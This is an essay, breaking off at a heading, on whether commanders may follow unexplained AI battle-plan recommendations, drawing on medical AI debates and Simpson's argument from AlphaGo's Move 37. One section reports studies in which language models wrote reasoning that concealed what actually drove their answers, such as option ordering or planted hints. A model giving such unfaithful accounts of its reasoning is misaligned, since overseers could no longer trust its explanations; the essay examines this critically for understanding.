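# Accuracy versus explainability in accepting black-box military recommendations

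## Unexplained advice and how commanders decide

Armed forces use decision-support systems for tasks ranging from tracking supplies to proposing targets. The software informs or recommends, and a human formally decides. Some systems can draft battle plans, and in some tests their plans have scored better than those of trained officers. Many systems learn from data, and their users cannot trace how they turn inputs into advice, which is why such advice is called a black-box recommendation. The dispute over whether a commander may rely on it draws on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict (the rules on conduct in war) and an argument from medicine, where some writers hold that tested accuracy can substitute for an explanation.

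In a hypothetical case, a brigade has to cross a river within two days. Its staff has drawn up two plans, one using a damaged bridge and the other a ford to the north. The brigade's decision-support system instead recommends crossing at the widest stretch of the river, in daylight, with the reserve going first. None of the officers would have proposed that, and two of them suspect a fault in the map data. Yet in the past year's exercises, umpires passed nine in ten of the system's plans and about six in ten of the staff's. The screen shows the plan and a score but no reasons, and the commander has until evening to decide.

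When does a system's better record justify a commander in following advice that nobody can explain? Lives depend on the choice, the commander must answer for it, and an enemy is trying to make the system's past performance a poor guide to how it will perform next.

### How advice normally reaches a commander

The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a reference guide for staffs, details the usual route to a decision. Officers first develop several courses of action, or candidate plans for the commander to choose from, and brief each one with its assumptions and risks. They then test the plans, often in a war game of action, reaction and counteraction in which an intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. Next they score the plans against criteria that the commander has approved. They have to show the commander the raw results and definitions behind the scores. This matters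 because one simple scoring method can treat a gallon of fuel as equal to a casualty. The staff recommends the plan it prefers and reports any significant disagreement. The commander may accept that plan, change it, or reject every plan and have the staff start again.

In practice, staffs do not always give commanders a real choice. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the process, describes staffs that habitually produce the one plan they were told to produce, "with two throwaways". From the Green Notebook's *What Are My Options?* (2024), an essay on advising commanders, criticizes staffs that present a plan simply as the "solution", because this cuts short the conversation about risk. Even after a poor briefing, though, the commander can ask somebody why the plan uses the ford and not the bridge. That matters because, under the U.S. Army's *AR 600–20*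 (2025), commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do, and they keep overall responsibility for work they delegate. The commander at the river has the end product of planning without the steps that would normally allow anyone to question it.

### Why a trained network is a black box

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems back to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. A patient user could, in principle, find the branch that led to a given output. Developers have since moved from writing rules by hand to training systems on data, often with neural networks.

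A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The software turns the input, such as an aerial photograph, into numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own set of weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it. Training sets the weights, rather than a person choosing each one. It starts with roughly random values, measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on many examples, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

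An engineer with access to a black-box network can print every weight and repeat every multiplication, but explaining what the numbers mean is hard, because no single weight stands for "soft river bank" or "enemy gun" and the output depends on a vast number of weights at once. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, defines a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs people know, but not the process that turns one into the other. Wood adds that the obstacle may be practical, where a system has too many interacting parts for anyone to read, or may lie deeper, in the nature of what the network has learned.

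### What an officer may want from an explanation

People who ask for an explanation may want to know how the system produced its recommendation, what reasons justify it, or what its provenance is. A system can supply one of these without the others.

A mechanistic explanation describes how a system's internal workings produced its output. Suppose an analyst examined the brigade's network and found that it scored the wide stretch highly because of a texture in the drone imagery that, in the training exercises, had tended to appear with plans the umpires liked. Even if that explanation were entirely correct, it would give the commander no reason to cross there and some reason to worry about the recommendation.

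Justifying reasons are the facts and goals that would make the crossing right, whether or not the system based its recommendation on them. An engineer officer might notice from the map that the river is shallow where it is wide, and that the enemy's guns cannot reach the far bank there. If both are true, they count in favour of the plan even if the system's calculation left out the guns. The commander could adopt the plan for these reasons and defend it without mentioning the system.

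Provenance is the record of the data the recommendation is based on, including their date and source. It might show that the water depths come from a survey made in a dry August four years earlier. The commander would still not know why the system preferred the wide stretch, but would know to send a patrol to measure the depths again.

Mechanistic explanations are the hardest of these to get, at least for large language models, which read and write text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. They gave an AI agent a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Agents with the tools predicted no better than agents with the transcript alone. One tool describes internal activity in plain language, but its descriptions explicitly stated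 a causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that did change the behaviour. The same kinds of tool have helped in tests where researchers had trained a model to hide a particular quirk, but they did not help here, where the behaviour had arisen on its own.

Changing the input and watching the output worked better. In one of the team's cases, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigating software renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The brigade's staff could similarly move the enemy guns on the digital map, run the system again and see whether the recommended crossing changes. They would learn what the recommendation depends on without learning how the network works, but only for the changes they tried.

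### Fluent reasons that may not be the real ones

Suppose the brigade's system is built on a language model. When asked for its reasons, it produces a page of them within seconds: the water is shallow, the enemy will not expect a daylight crossing, and the reserve is the freshest unit. The page reads like a good staff briefing, but it may not describe the process that produced the plan.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, review evidence on this point from chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write before their answers. They call this reasoning faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. In one experiment, researchers reordered multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position. The models often chose that position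 even when it was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the written reasoning never mentioned the ordering. In another, researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. A third team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. The model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had also used something like a memorised table of approximate sums.

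The reasoning about the reordered options is the more serious failure because it misleads the reader about what decided the answer, while the explanation of the addition leaves out part of how the model reached a correct one. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge a criticism that planted-answer tests can overstate the problem. But Karvonen and colleagues, who planted nothing, also found unfaithful reasoning in newer reasoning models. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) also concludes that written reasoning is often rationalisation after the fact, but it relies on many of the same experiments and so adds little independent evidence.

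Researchers often take a model's written reasons at face value. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and found 217 whose central claims depended on the text being a true account of the model's reasoning. The share was higher among papers on autonomous systems, at 14 out of 37.

The brigade's page of reasons still has a use. Barez and colleagues themselves want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring. An officer can treat each line as a possible justifying reason and check whether it is true, for example whether the water is shallow. But it would be a mistake to read the page as evidence about the system, and to conclude that it weighed the depth of the water and would have chosen another site had the river been deep. The page's persuasiveness is also weak evidence, because the justifications language models fabricate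 tend to fit what the user already expects, as Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*.

### What a good record measures

If a system's reasons are missing or doubtful, the commander has only its track record to judge by. A useful record shows validated reliability, which is a success rate measured on known outcomes for a stated task under stated conditions.

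Real exercises have produced figures much like the invented ones in the river example. According to *Human machine teaming in battle management*, the U.S. Air Force's account of the DASH 3 experiment, 97 per cent of the best AI tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid. Human planners typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that at least one of the tools in the experiment produced more plans than the humans, in less time and with fewer errors.

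That gap is large, and it would be odd for a commander to ignore it, but the evidence is narrower than it looks. The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, not AI planning in general, and the "outcome" was an evaluation of the plan, which no force carried out. In an earlier round, DASH-2, algorithms wrote attack plans roughly 400 times faster than people did, but not all of the plans were viable, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. A rate measured for one tool on one set of problems has to be measured again for a new tool or a new kind of problem. Probasco and colleagues point to research that found few tactical or operational models had ever been adequately validated, apart from those built on physics.

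### Objects, targets and plans

How much a record can prove also depends on what the system recommends. Classifying an object is the easiest task to test. For example, testers can show software thousands of images of tanks and lorries and count how often it confuses them, because they know what each image contains.

A system that nominates a target goes further by proposing a thing or a person for attack. This usually involves a claim about who someone is, what they do and where they are now. If the claim is wrong, people may die, and the attacker may never find out about the mistake. Even a correct label does not settle whether the attack is lawful.

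Plans can't be checked against a known right answer. Once a brigade has crossed a river at one point, nobody can see how the other crossings would have gone, so testers have to rely on umpires, simulations and the opinions of experienced officers. A bad plan can lead to the loss of a whole formation, but a staff usually has more time to examine a plan than an air-defence crew has to examine a radar track.

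These differences affect how much an explanation is needed. Wood argues that explanations mainly serve the engineers who design and repair a system, while the people who deploy it need to be able to predict what it will do. The argument is convincing for a ship's close-in defence gun, which identifies threats largely by their speed and heading. A crew that knows when the gun works and when it fails can use it responsibly without knowing why. Wood extends the point to opaque systems if their users have trained with them closely enough to predict their behaviour. The river plan does not easily meet that condition, because the staff did not expect it.

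Wood and colleagues argue for similar reasons that a criticism of one type of military AI does not automatically apply to another. The same must hold for praise, so a system's good record at spotting vehicles is no evidence that it can plan a river crossing.

### The systems in use in 2026

Probasco and colleagues sort the available systems by task. Some support situational awareness, such as by mapping friendly and enemy forces. Others help with planning and execution, including resupply, target selection and drafting courses of action. A third group makes predictions, from when machine parts will fail to when unrest will break out. The awareness tools that Wood and colleagues describe include Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite, radar and other data, detects and tracks objects, and takes questions in plain English. They also describe the face-recognition system that Clearview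 AI has offered to Ukraine, and call its overall reliability unclear.

*Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes logistics software that technical experts built with staff of U.S. Transportation Command during the war with Iran. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a product for generating targets faster than any staff could. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that such targeting may move too fast for the people who are meant to check it. Allies are also adopting decision-support tools, and CSET's *Coalition Operations* found that the main obstacles they face are political or bureaucratic.

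A single product can combine these categories. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy", built on a language model, that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, generate courses of action and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. An officer using such a product can ask what a vehicle is and then how to attack it in the same window, and may not know which of the two answers comes from a task that anyone has tested.

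## Tested accuracy instead of explanation in medicine

Doctors also receive advice from black-box software, and they have far more known outcomes to test it against than armies do. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that well-tested accuracy can justify relying on such advice. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* examined 34 papers on the dispute and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. It treats London as the figurehead of those who put accuracy first, and Luciano Floridi, who wants explainability to become a fifth principle of biomedical ethics, as the figurehead of the other side.

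### London's argument

London begins by granting that explanation is often a mark of expertise. A structural engineer knows which properties of the site, materials and design determine whether a bridge will stand. The engineer can measure these properties for a particular river, simulate the loads, and tell the client which features are negotiable. This explanation lets outsiders judge the decision, hold the engineer to account for avoidable mistakes, and see that the choice was not arbitrary.

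Relying on explanation only works where people know the causes fairly completely, and in medicine they often do not. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that the drug had an effect. Theories about how a drug should work are a much weaker guide, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

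Some plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. A similarly mistaken theory led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, combined with bone marrow transplants. A doctor could have given these patients a clear and sensible-sounding explanation of the treatment, but the explanation would have been wrong.

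London adds that doctors' own judgement is hard to inspect. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trials, so doctors adjust for factors such as age and other illnesses. It may be unclear what information they used, or whether an equally qualified colleague would have reached the same conclusion. A hospital that rejects software for being opaque may therefore end up relying on human judgement that is also opaque and is harder to test and improve.

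London concludes from this that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice". Patients are harmed if the simpler model misses cancers that the more accurate one would have found. But London would accept the simpler model given concrete assurance that its benefits made up for the lost accuracy, and the argument applies only where causal knowledge is poor. Whether the brigade's damaged bridge can carry a tank is an engineering question, and the commander can reasonably expect an explanation of the answer. How the enemy will react to the crossing is more like a medical question.

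The comparison with drugs has limits too. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, call it a powerful reply to anyone who would ban opaque systems altogether, but they point out that someone can accept it and still prefer an interpretable system, meaning one whose workings its users can understand. A doctor who is happy to prescribe aspirin might still choose a better-understood drug that worked just as well.

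### The patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example in this debate, a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a single weight. AUC is the probability that a model will give a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

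The researchers also tried a system that produces readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients that care.

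The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same data. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what other patterns might need fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive care, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The team decided to use only models that people could read, such as logistic regression, in which they could easily find and change the weight for asthma.

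Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a model that adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

risk score = constant + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age and cancer) + …

Each f is a separate function that a doctor can view as a graph of how much each value raises or lowers the predicted risk. A few terms cover pairs of facts, such as age and cancer together. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and the team could delete or redraw that term. The worry about other hidden patterns was reasonable, because the graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

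London draws a different lesson. The model correctly predicted who was likely to die under standard care, and a hospital could use it to find patients who need more than standard care. Its predictions were wrong only if read as showing who would die without treatment, which nobody could learn from the data because every patient's outcome reflected the care they had received. On this view, the mistake was to use the model for a decision on which nobody had validated it, and the remedy is to test it on the exact decision the hospital will make.

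London is right about the mismatch, but the usual test would not have exposed it. Developers normally set some patients aside during training and check the model's predictions on them afterwards. Here, the asthmatic patients in that group would also have gone to intensive care, so the prediction that they would survive would have looked accurate. A trial in which hospitals acted on the predictions could have revealed the error, but only by putting asthmatic patients at risk. Reading the model revealed the error earlier, so Caruana (2017) insists that an expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, even if its AUC is 0.95.

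Reading the model worked, however, because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The finding about chest pain still needed further investigation. London also warns that a readable model can tempt people to treat its associations as causes. For the brigade at the river, the choice of test is more pressing. The system's record shows how often umpires passed its plans, but the commander needs to know whether the brigade will get across.

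### London's conditions and the Swedish trial

London sets demanding conditions for relying on a black box. Regulators should limit each system to specific tasks on which testers have shown it to be accurate, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Developers should test it on varied data that reflect the places where doctors will use it, and find out where it becomes inaccurate. Researchers should then compare it with current practice in a prospective trial, which follows patients from the decision onward and measures outcomes that matter to them. Hospitals should keep auditing the system once it is in use, because clinical practice changes.

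A Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), largely meets these conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each woman either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the images before switching the marks on. The radiologists made every decision about whether to recall a woman for more tests.

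Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, which was almost exactly the same size. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was about the same in both groups.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, gives the final results and adds interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the standard group. Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per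 cent rise. The researchers had set out to show that AI support was at most 20 per cent worse than standard screening on this measure, and the upper limit of 18 per cent was narrowly within that margin. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) therefore overstates the result in its headline claim that the method reduces later diagnoses by 12 per cent.

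The raw counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also make the higher detection rate harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but doctors diagnosed only 11 fewer interval cancers there, 82 against 93. Since random assignment should have made the groups alike, most of the extra cancers would probably otherwise have been found more than two years later, or never. Screening is meant to find dangerous cancers early, but it can also find cancers that would never have caused harm and lead to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring, but longer follow-up is needed to tell how many women benefited.

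The trial had a clearly named task and a prospective comparison with current practice. The evidence on varied data is more mixed. According to ecancer, developers had trained and tested the software on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The trial itself took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Programmes elsewhere have also reported gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rates rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings in Denmark, and were 6.7 with AI against 5.7 without it in a large German study.

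These figures do not form a single general record for AI in mammography, because programmes use the software differently. In one earlier trial it replaced one of two radiologists, and in a Korean study it assisted a single reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled these two with the Swedish trial and found an average rise in detection of 13 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 17 per cent fall to a 55 per cent rise. It advised against using the average because the trials had addressed different questions.

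Continued audit is so far mostly an intention. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, has called for continuous monitoring. Monitoring is needed because companies update their software. The Swedish radiologists used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 and found that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 per cent. A hospital that installs the improved version is no longer using exactly the product that the trial tested.

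The trial is also only partly a test of unexplained advice. When the software marked a suspicious area, the radiologist could look at it. In one case the mark circled a small mass with spiky edges, which turned out to be an invasive cancer five millimetres across. The radiologist did not need to know why the software had marked the mass, because its appearance justified recalling the woman. Radiologists also often disagreed with the software. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women with the very highest scores, although they had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

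Low scores required more trust in the software, because a score of 7 or below came with no marks to check and meant that no second radiologist would read the images. The decision to skip the second reading relied on the software's tested accuracy, although one radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Gommers has said that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI.

### Is the explainable model really less accurate?

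London's charge of lethal prejudice holds only if the simpler model is less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that it often is not. As Hatherley and colleagues summarise her argument, simple models can match neural networks when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure, as they often do in medicine. Developers who can read a model can find its faults and process the data better next time, so the readable model may end up more accurate. Rudin would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only if developers had shown that no interpretable model could do as well.

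The pneumonia data support this. The readable model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which are harder to interpret. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the readable model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the original project.

Rudin does not think that explaining a black box afterwards is enough. Peters (2022) quotes Rudin's reason in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*: an explanation that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. A simpler explanation may therefore misdescribe the model in some cases. LIME, a popular tool, varies the input slightly, measures how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. For a diagnostic system, LIME might produce "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu", although the system never used that formula.

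The review of 34 papers offers a mathematical reply to Rudin. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all the algorithms that could do a task, so the best explainable one can at most equal the best overall:

highest accuracy among explainable algorithms ≤ highest accuracy among all algorithms

This is true, but it does little to settle the dispute. The two sides of the inequality can be equal, and Rudin's argument requires only that they are. The inequality also concerns the best algorithms anyone could build, while a hospital must choose among existing ones.

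London could accept Rudin's evidence and keep the argument, because choosing the simpler of two equally accurate models would not cause deaths. They would still disagree about the burden of proof, which Rudin places on people who want to use a black box and London places on people who would give up accuracy to avoid one. The Swedish trial cannot settle this disagreement because it compared the software with radiologists working without AI, not with an interpretable program. Rudin's position is harder to defend for images than for tables of facts, although Hatherley and colleagues cite studies that made image-reading networks more interpretable with little loss of accuracy.

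### What if doctors do not use it?

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors use it well. Researchers have found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform consistently well. This is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who regard it as opaque. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do more good.

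Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors working alone are right in 80 of 100 cases, a black box in 92 and an interpretable system in 88. If doctors follow the black box 40 per cent of the time, regardless of whether it is right, they will be right in about 85 cases (0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 80). If they follow the interpretable system 90 per cent of the time, they will be right in about 87. Doctors would therefore be right in about two fewer cases with the black box, even though it is the more accurate system.

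Doctors may also want something other than accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews in which some medical practitioners saw an AI system as a way to flag suspicious areas for them to interpret themselves. One said that for this purpose the system "doesn't have to be very accurate". Such users may care more about why the system chose an area.

London's conditions already deal with part of this objection, because a prospective trial measures what happens when real doctors use the system, including how often they ignore it. Trust can also grow without explanations. In the Swedish trial, AI support raised cancer detection by 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women and by 29 per cent in the full group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become used to the software and gained confidence as they learned what had happened to the women they recalled, but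 the trial did not test this. Trust would not grow this way where people rarely learn whether the advice was right.

In 2022 Hatherley and colleagues could also point to a lack of evidence that even very accurate medical AI improved patients' health. The Swedish trial has weakened that point, since radiologists using AI found more cancers and did less work. But the fall in interval cancers may be due to chance, and nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die.

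### Are people just as opaque?

London's remark about doctors' hidden judgement is part of a wider argument. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In an experiment that supports this view, researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly swapped the pictures. Most participants did not notice and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

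Peters accepts that people often misreport why they decided something, but argues that giving reasons also affects what they do next. People who explain a decision tend to commit themselves to thinking and acting in line with the explanation, which makes them easier to predict. Philosophers call this mindshaping. If a surgeon says that a tumour needs an operation because of its size, colleagues can hold the surgeon to that reasoning with the next patient. Even if size was not the real reason for the first decision, the explanation can still help predict the next one. Software that explains a black box does not change how the black box behaves, but users may expect it to because they are used to dealing with people.

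Peters allows that algorithms may be more accurate overall, and does not claim that human decisions are always more transparent or trustworthy. The point is therefore compatible with London's conclusion, which rests only on the premise that a doctor's ability to give reasons does not guarantee good results. But Peters describes something that an accuracy figure leaves out. If a staff officer recommends the ford because the enemy's guns cannot reach it, the commander can expect that officer to reconsider when the guns move. With the brigade's system, the staff would have to test whether the recommendation changes.

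### Reliable advice and the decision to act

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) offers a theory, computational reliabilism, of why a doctor can be justified in believing an output without seeing how the software produced it. Under this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably gives correct results, and people can have good evidence of reliability without transparency. Such evidence includes validation tests, checks that results hold up when conditions vary, expert judgement and a record of past successes and failures.

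They then separate believing the output from acting on it. A doctor may be justified in believing that a tumour is malignant and still have to decide, with the patient, whether to operate. Reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on the software's advice. This distinction limits London's argument, which works better for a system that reports a fact, such as the presence of a cancer, than for one that recommends an action, because an action also depends on what people value and which risks they accept.

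*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) similarly limits the system's role. It opposes using AI to largely replace human decision-making, with people left to check the output, but accepts opaque systems as support, even for high-risk decisions, as long as people can still explain what they decided. The review of 34 papers likewise rejects autonomous black boxes but accepts those that doctors use alongside other evidence. It compares these systems to clinical guidelines, in which about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors weigh those recommendations against everything else they know about a patient.

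### What the argument needs from medicine

London's argument depends on having many similar cases. The Swedish radiologists examined the same part of the body, from standard angles, in more than 100,000 women. Even then, the trial was too small to establish whether a 12 per cent difference in interval cancers was real. A success rate from a few dozen varied cases would be far less certain, and it would be harder to know whether it applied to the next case.

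Testing accuracy also depends on learning the outcomes. Pathologists examined tissue from the women radiologists recalled, and a cancer registry recorded the tumours that screening had missed. The researchers could therefore count both false alarms and missed cancers, although they could not tell which of the extra cancers would have become dangerous.

A tumour does not change its appearance to get past diagnostic software, as an enemy who had studied a military system might. The accuracy of medical software can still drift as clinics change their machines and populations grow older, but audits can catch this.

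Finally, patients can refuse. Women in the Swedish trial received information about it with their invitations and could opt out and have standard screening instead. Only 172 of 106,106 did. This was a modest safeguard, because the ethics authority had waived written consent, but soldiers and civilians have less protection when a commander follows a system's advice.

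## A commander offered a plan the staff cannot understand

Soldiers cannot refuse an order in the way a patient can refuse treatment. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that commanders therefore have less freedom than patients to insist on an explanation. He argues that if a military knows a system's plan will serve the mission better and at less risk, its commanders have a duty to follow the plan, even if nobody on the staff understands it.

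### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 possible moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games, too many for any computer to examine. DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through selected lines of play. It learned from human games and then by playing against itself thousands of times, which reinforced the kinds of move that led to wins, including some that people had dismissed as unwise.

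In 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, a move players normally avoid. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. One commentator called it "totally unthinkable". Fan Hui, the European champion and a judge at the match, said afterwards that humans never play it because it is bad, and added "we don't know why". AlphaGo won the game, and later commentators treated the move as decisive.

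Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military systems to show it too. Some recommendations will match what a commander would have done anyway. The largest advantage will come from those that look wasteful or dangerous, because they could exploit an enemy's mistakes and throw the enemy off balance. But people could call move 37 brilliant only after seeing how the game went, and a commander has to decide before seeing the outcome, when a brilliant plan and a blunder may look the same.

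### A tank where infantry would go

In Simpson's military example, a system recommends sending a main battle tank into a town where a commander would normally send infantry on foot. Armies avoid this because tanks are vulnerable to enemy infantry among buildings. Simpson attributes a significant share of Russia's casualties in the first year of its invasion of Ukraine to commanders who broke such rules. The commander sees only the recommendation, but the system may have calculated that there are almost no enemy infantry in the streets. It may also have calculated that the enemy is preparing positions beyond the town that would block a crucial bridge, and that only a tank has the speed and firepower to dislodge them.

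Following the recommendation puts the crew at risk, and also the mission, because a tank sent to the wrong place is unavailable where it is needed. Even if the plan is better overall, it moves danger from the infantry who would have cleared the streets to the tank's crew, who may never find out about the exchange.

### From a track record to a duty

Simpson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The plan conflicts with accepted military principles, so the commander cannot use those principles to judge it. The only guide left is how reliable the system's recommendations are in general.
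2. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the people who develop, buy and authorise the system.
3. A commander who uses the system as those people have directed is therefore not to blame if the plan turns out badly. Responsibility, and any blame, moves to the institutions that authorise and regulate the system.
4. Commanders must achieve their objectives with as little risk as possible to their own soldiers and to civilians. If their military knows that the system's plan does this better, they have a duty to follow it.

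Simpson says responsibility also shifts when a recommendation surprises nobody, so commanders would lose the praise for victories along with the blame for defeats. Their remaining task would be to check that the system suits the situation. Perhaps nobody deserves blame when such a plan ends in deaths, provided that its expected benefits justified the risk to innocent people.

Simpson argues that a human can approve a decision without being responsible for it. In Simpson's example, a ship's gun must hit 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds while a sailor holds down a button to authorise each shot. The sailor has no time to judge any of the shots, and it would be exploitative to hold the sailor liable for a mistake. Simpson thinks the commander with an unintelligible plan is in a similar position. The comparison is strained because the commander at the river has until evening, which is long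 enough to question the map data, send out a patrol and run the system again.

The premise that only the general record can guide the commander is also too strong. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 war game at the U.S. Army War College. A team asked Donovan, a system running the language model GPT-4o, for a plan and built on its answer. Half an hour later the players realised that the plan ignored limits on their resources. One of them still deferred to it, saying "The machine said it was okay", and the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. This is a single anecdote about a model that was old by late 2026, but the players could find the fault without seeing inside the model, by comparing the plan with the forces they had.

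Moving the blame to institutions is also difficult. U.S. Army regulations keep commanders responsible for work they delegate, though this doesn't settle whether a court would excuse them. On Simpson's own account of war, commanders will still have to decide whether to trust a system they have trained with, because exercises cannot reproduce a real enemy who adapts. If that is right, the evidence behind the authorisation can go out of date during a campaign, and the commander may notice before the authorities do. The commander then has a large responsibility to check that the situation still suits the system.

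### Why a patient may insist on reasons

Simpson considers an objection from medical ethics. Some writers argue that even a system with better results can damage the trust between doctor and patient, or stop them from deciding on a treatment together. Simpson accepts that these concerns could justify limits on medical AI, because the patient bears the risk. A patient is entitled to ignore an accurate but unexplained diagnosis, giving up some chance of recovery for the sake of autonomy.

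When a commander rejects a better plan because it lacks an explanation, other people bear the consequences. Soldiers in a professional army accept a high level of risk when they join, and from then on they must follow orders. In return, their superiors have a duty of care to expose them only to the risks that the campaign requires. Simpson concludes that commanders must not give up better results for "softer" values such as being able to explain a decision.

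This argument is convincing against a commander who rejects a plan mainly because it would be awkward to defend afterwards. Simpson points out that commanders who trust their own judgement can always justify themselves by their profession's accepted standards, even if the result is worse. But an explanation may not always be a softer value.

### What soldiers are owed

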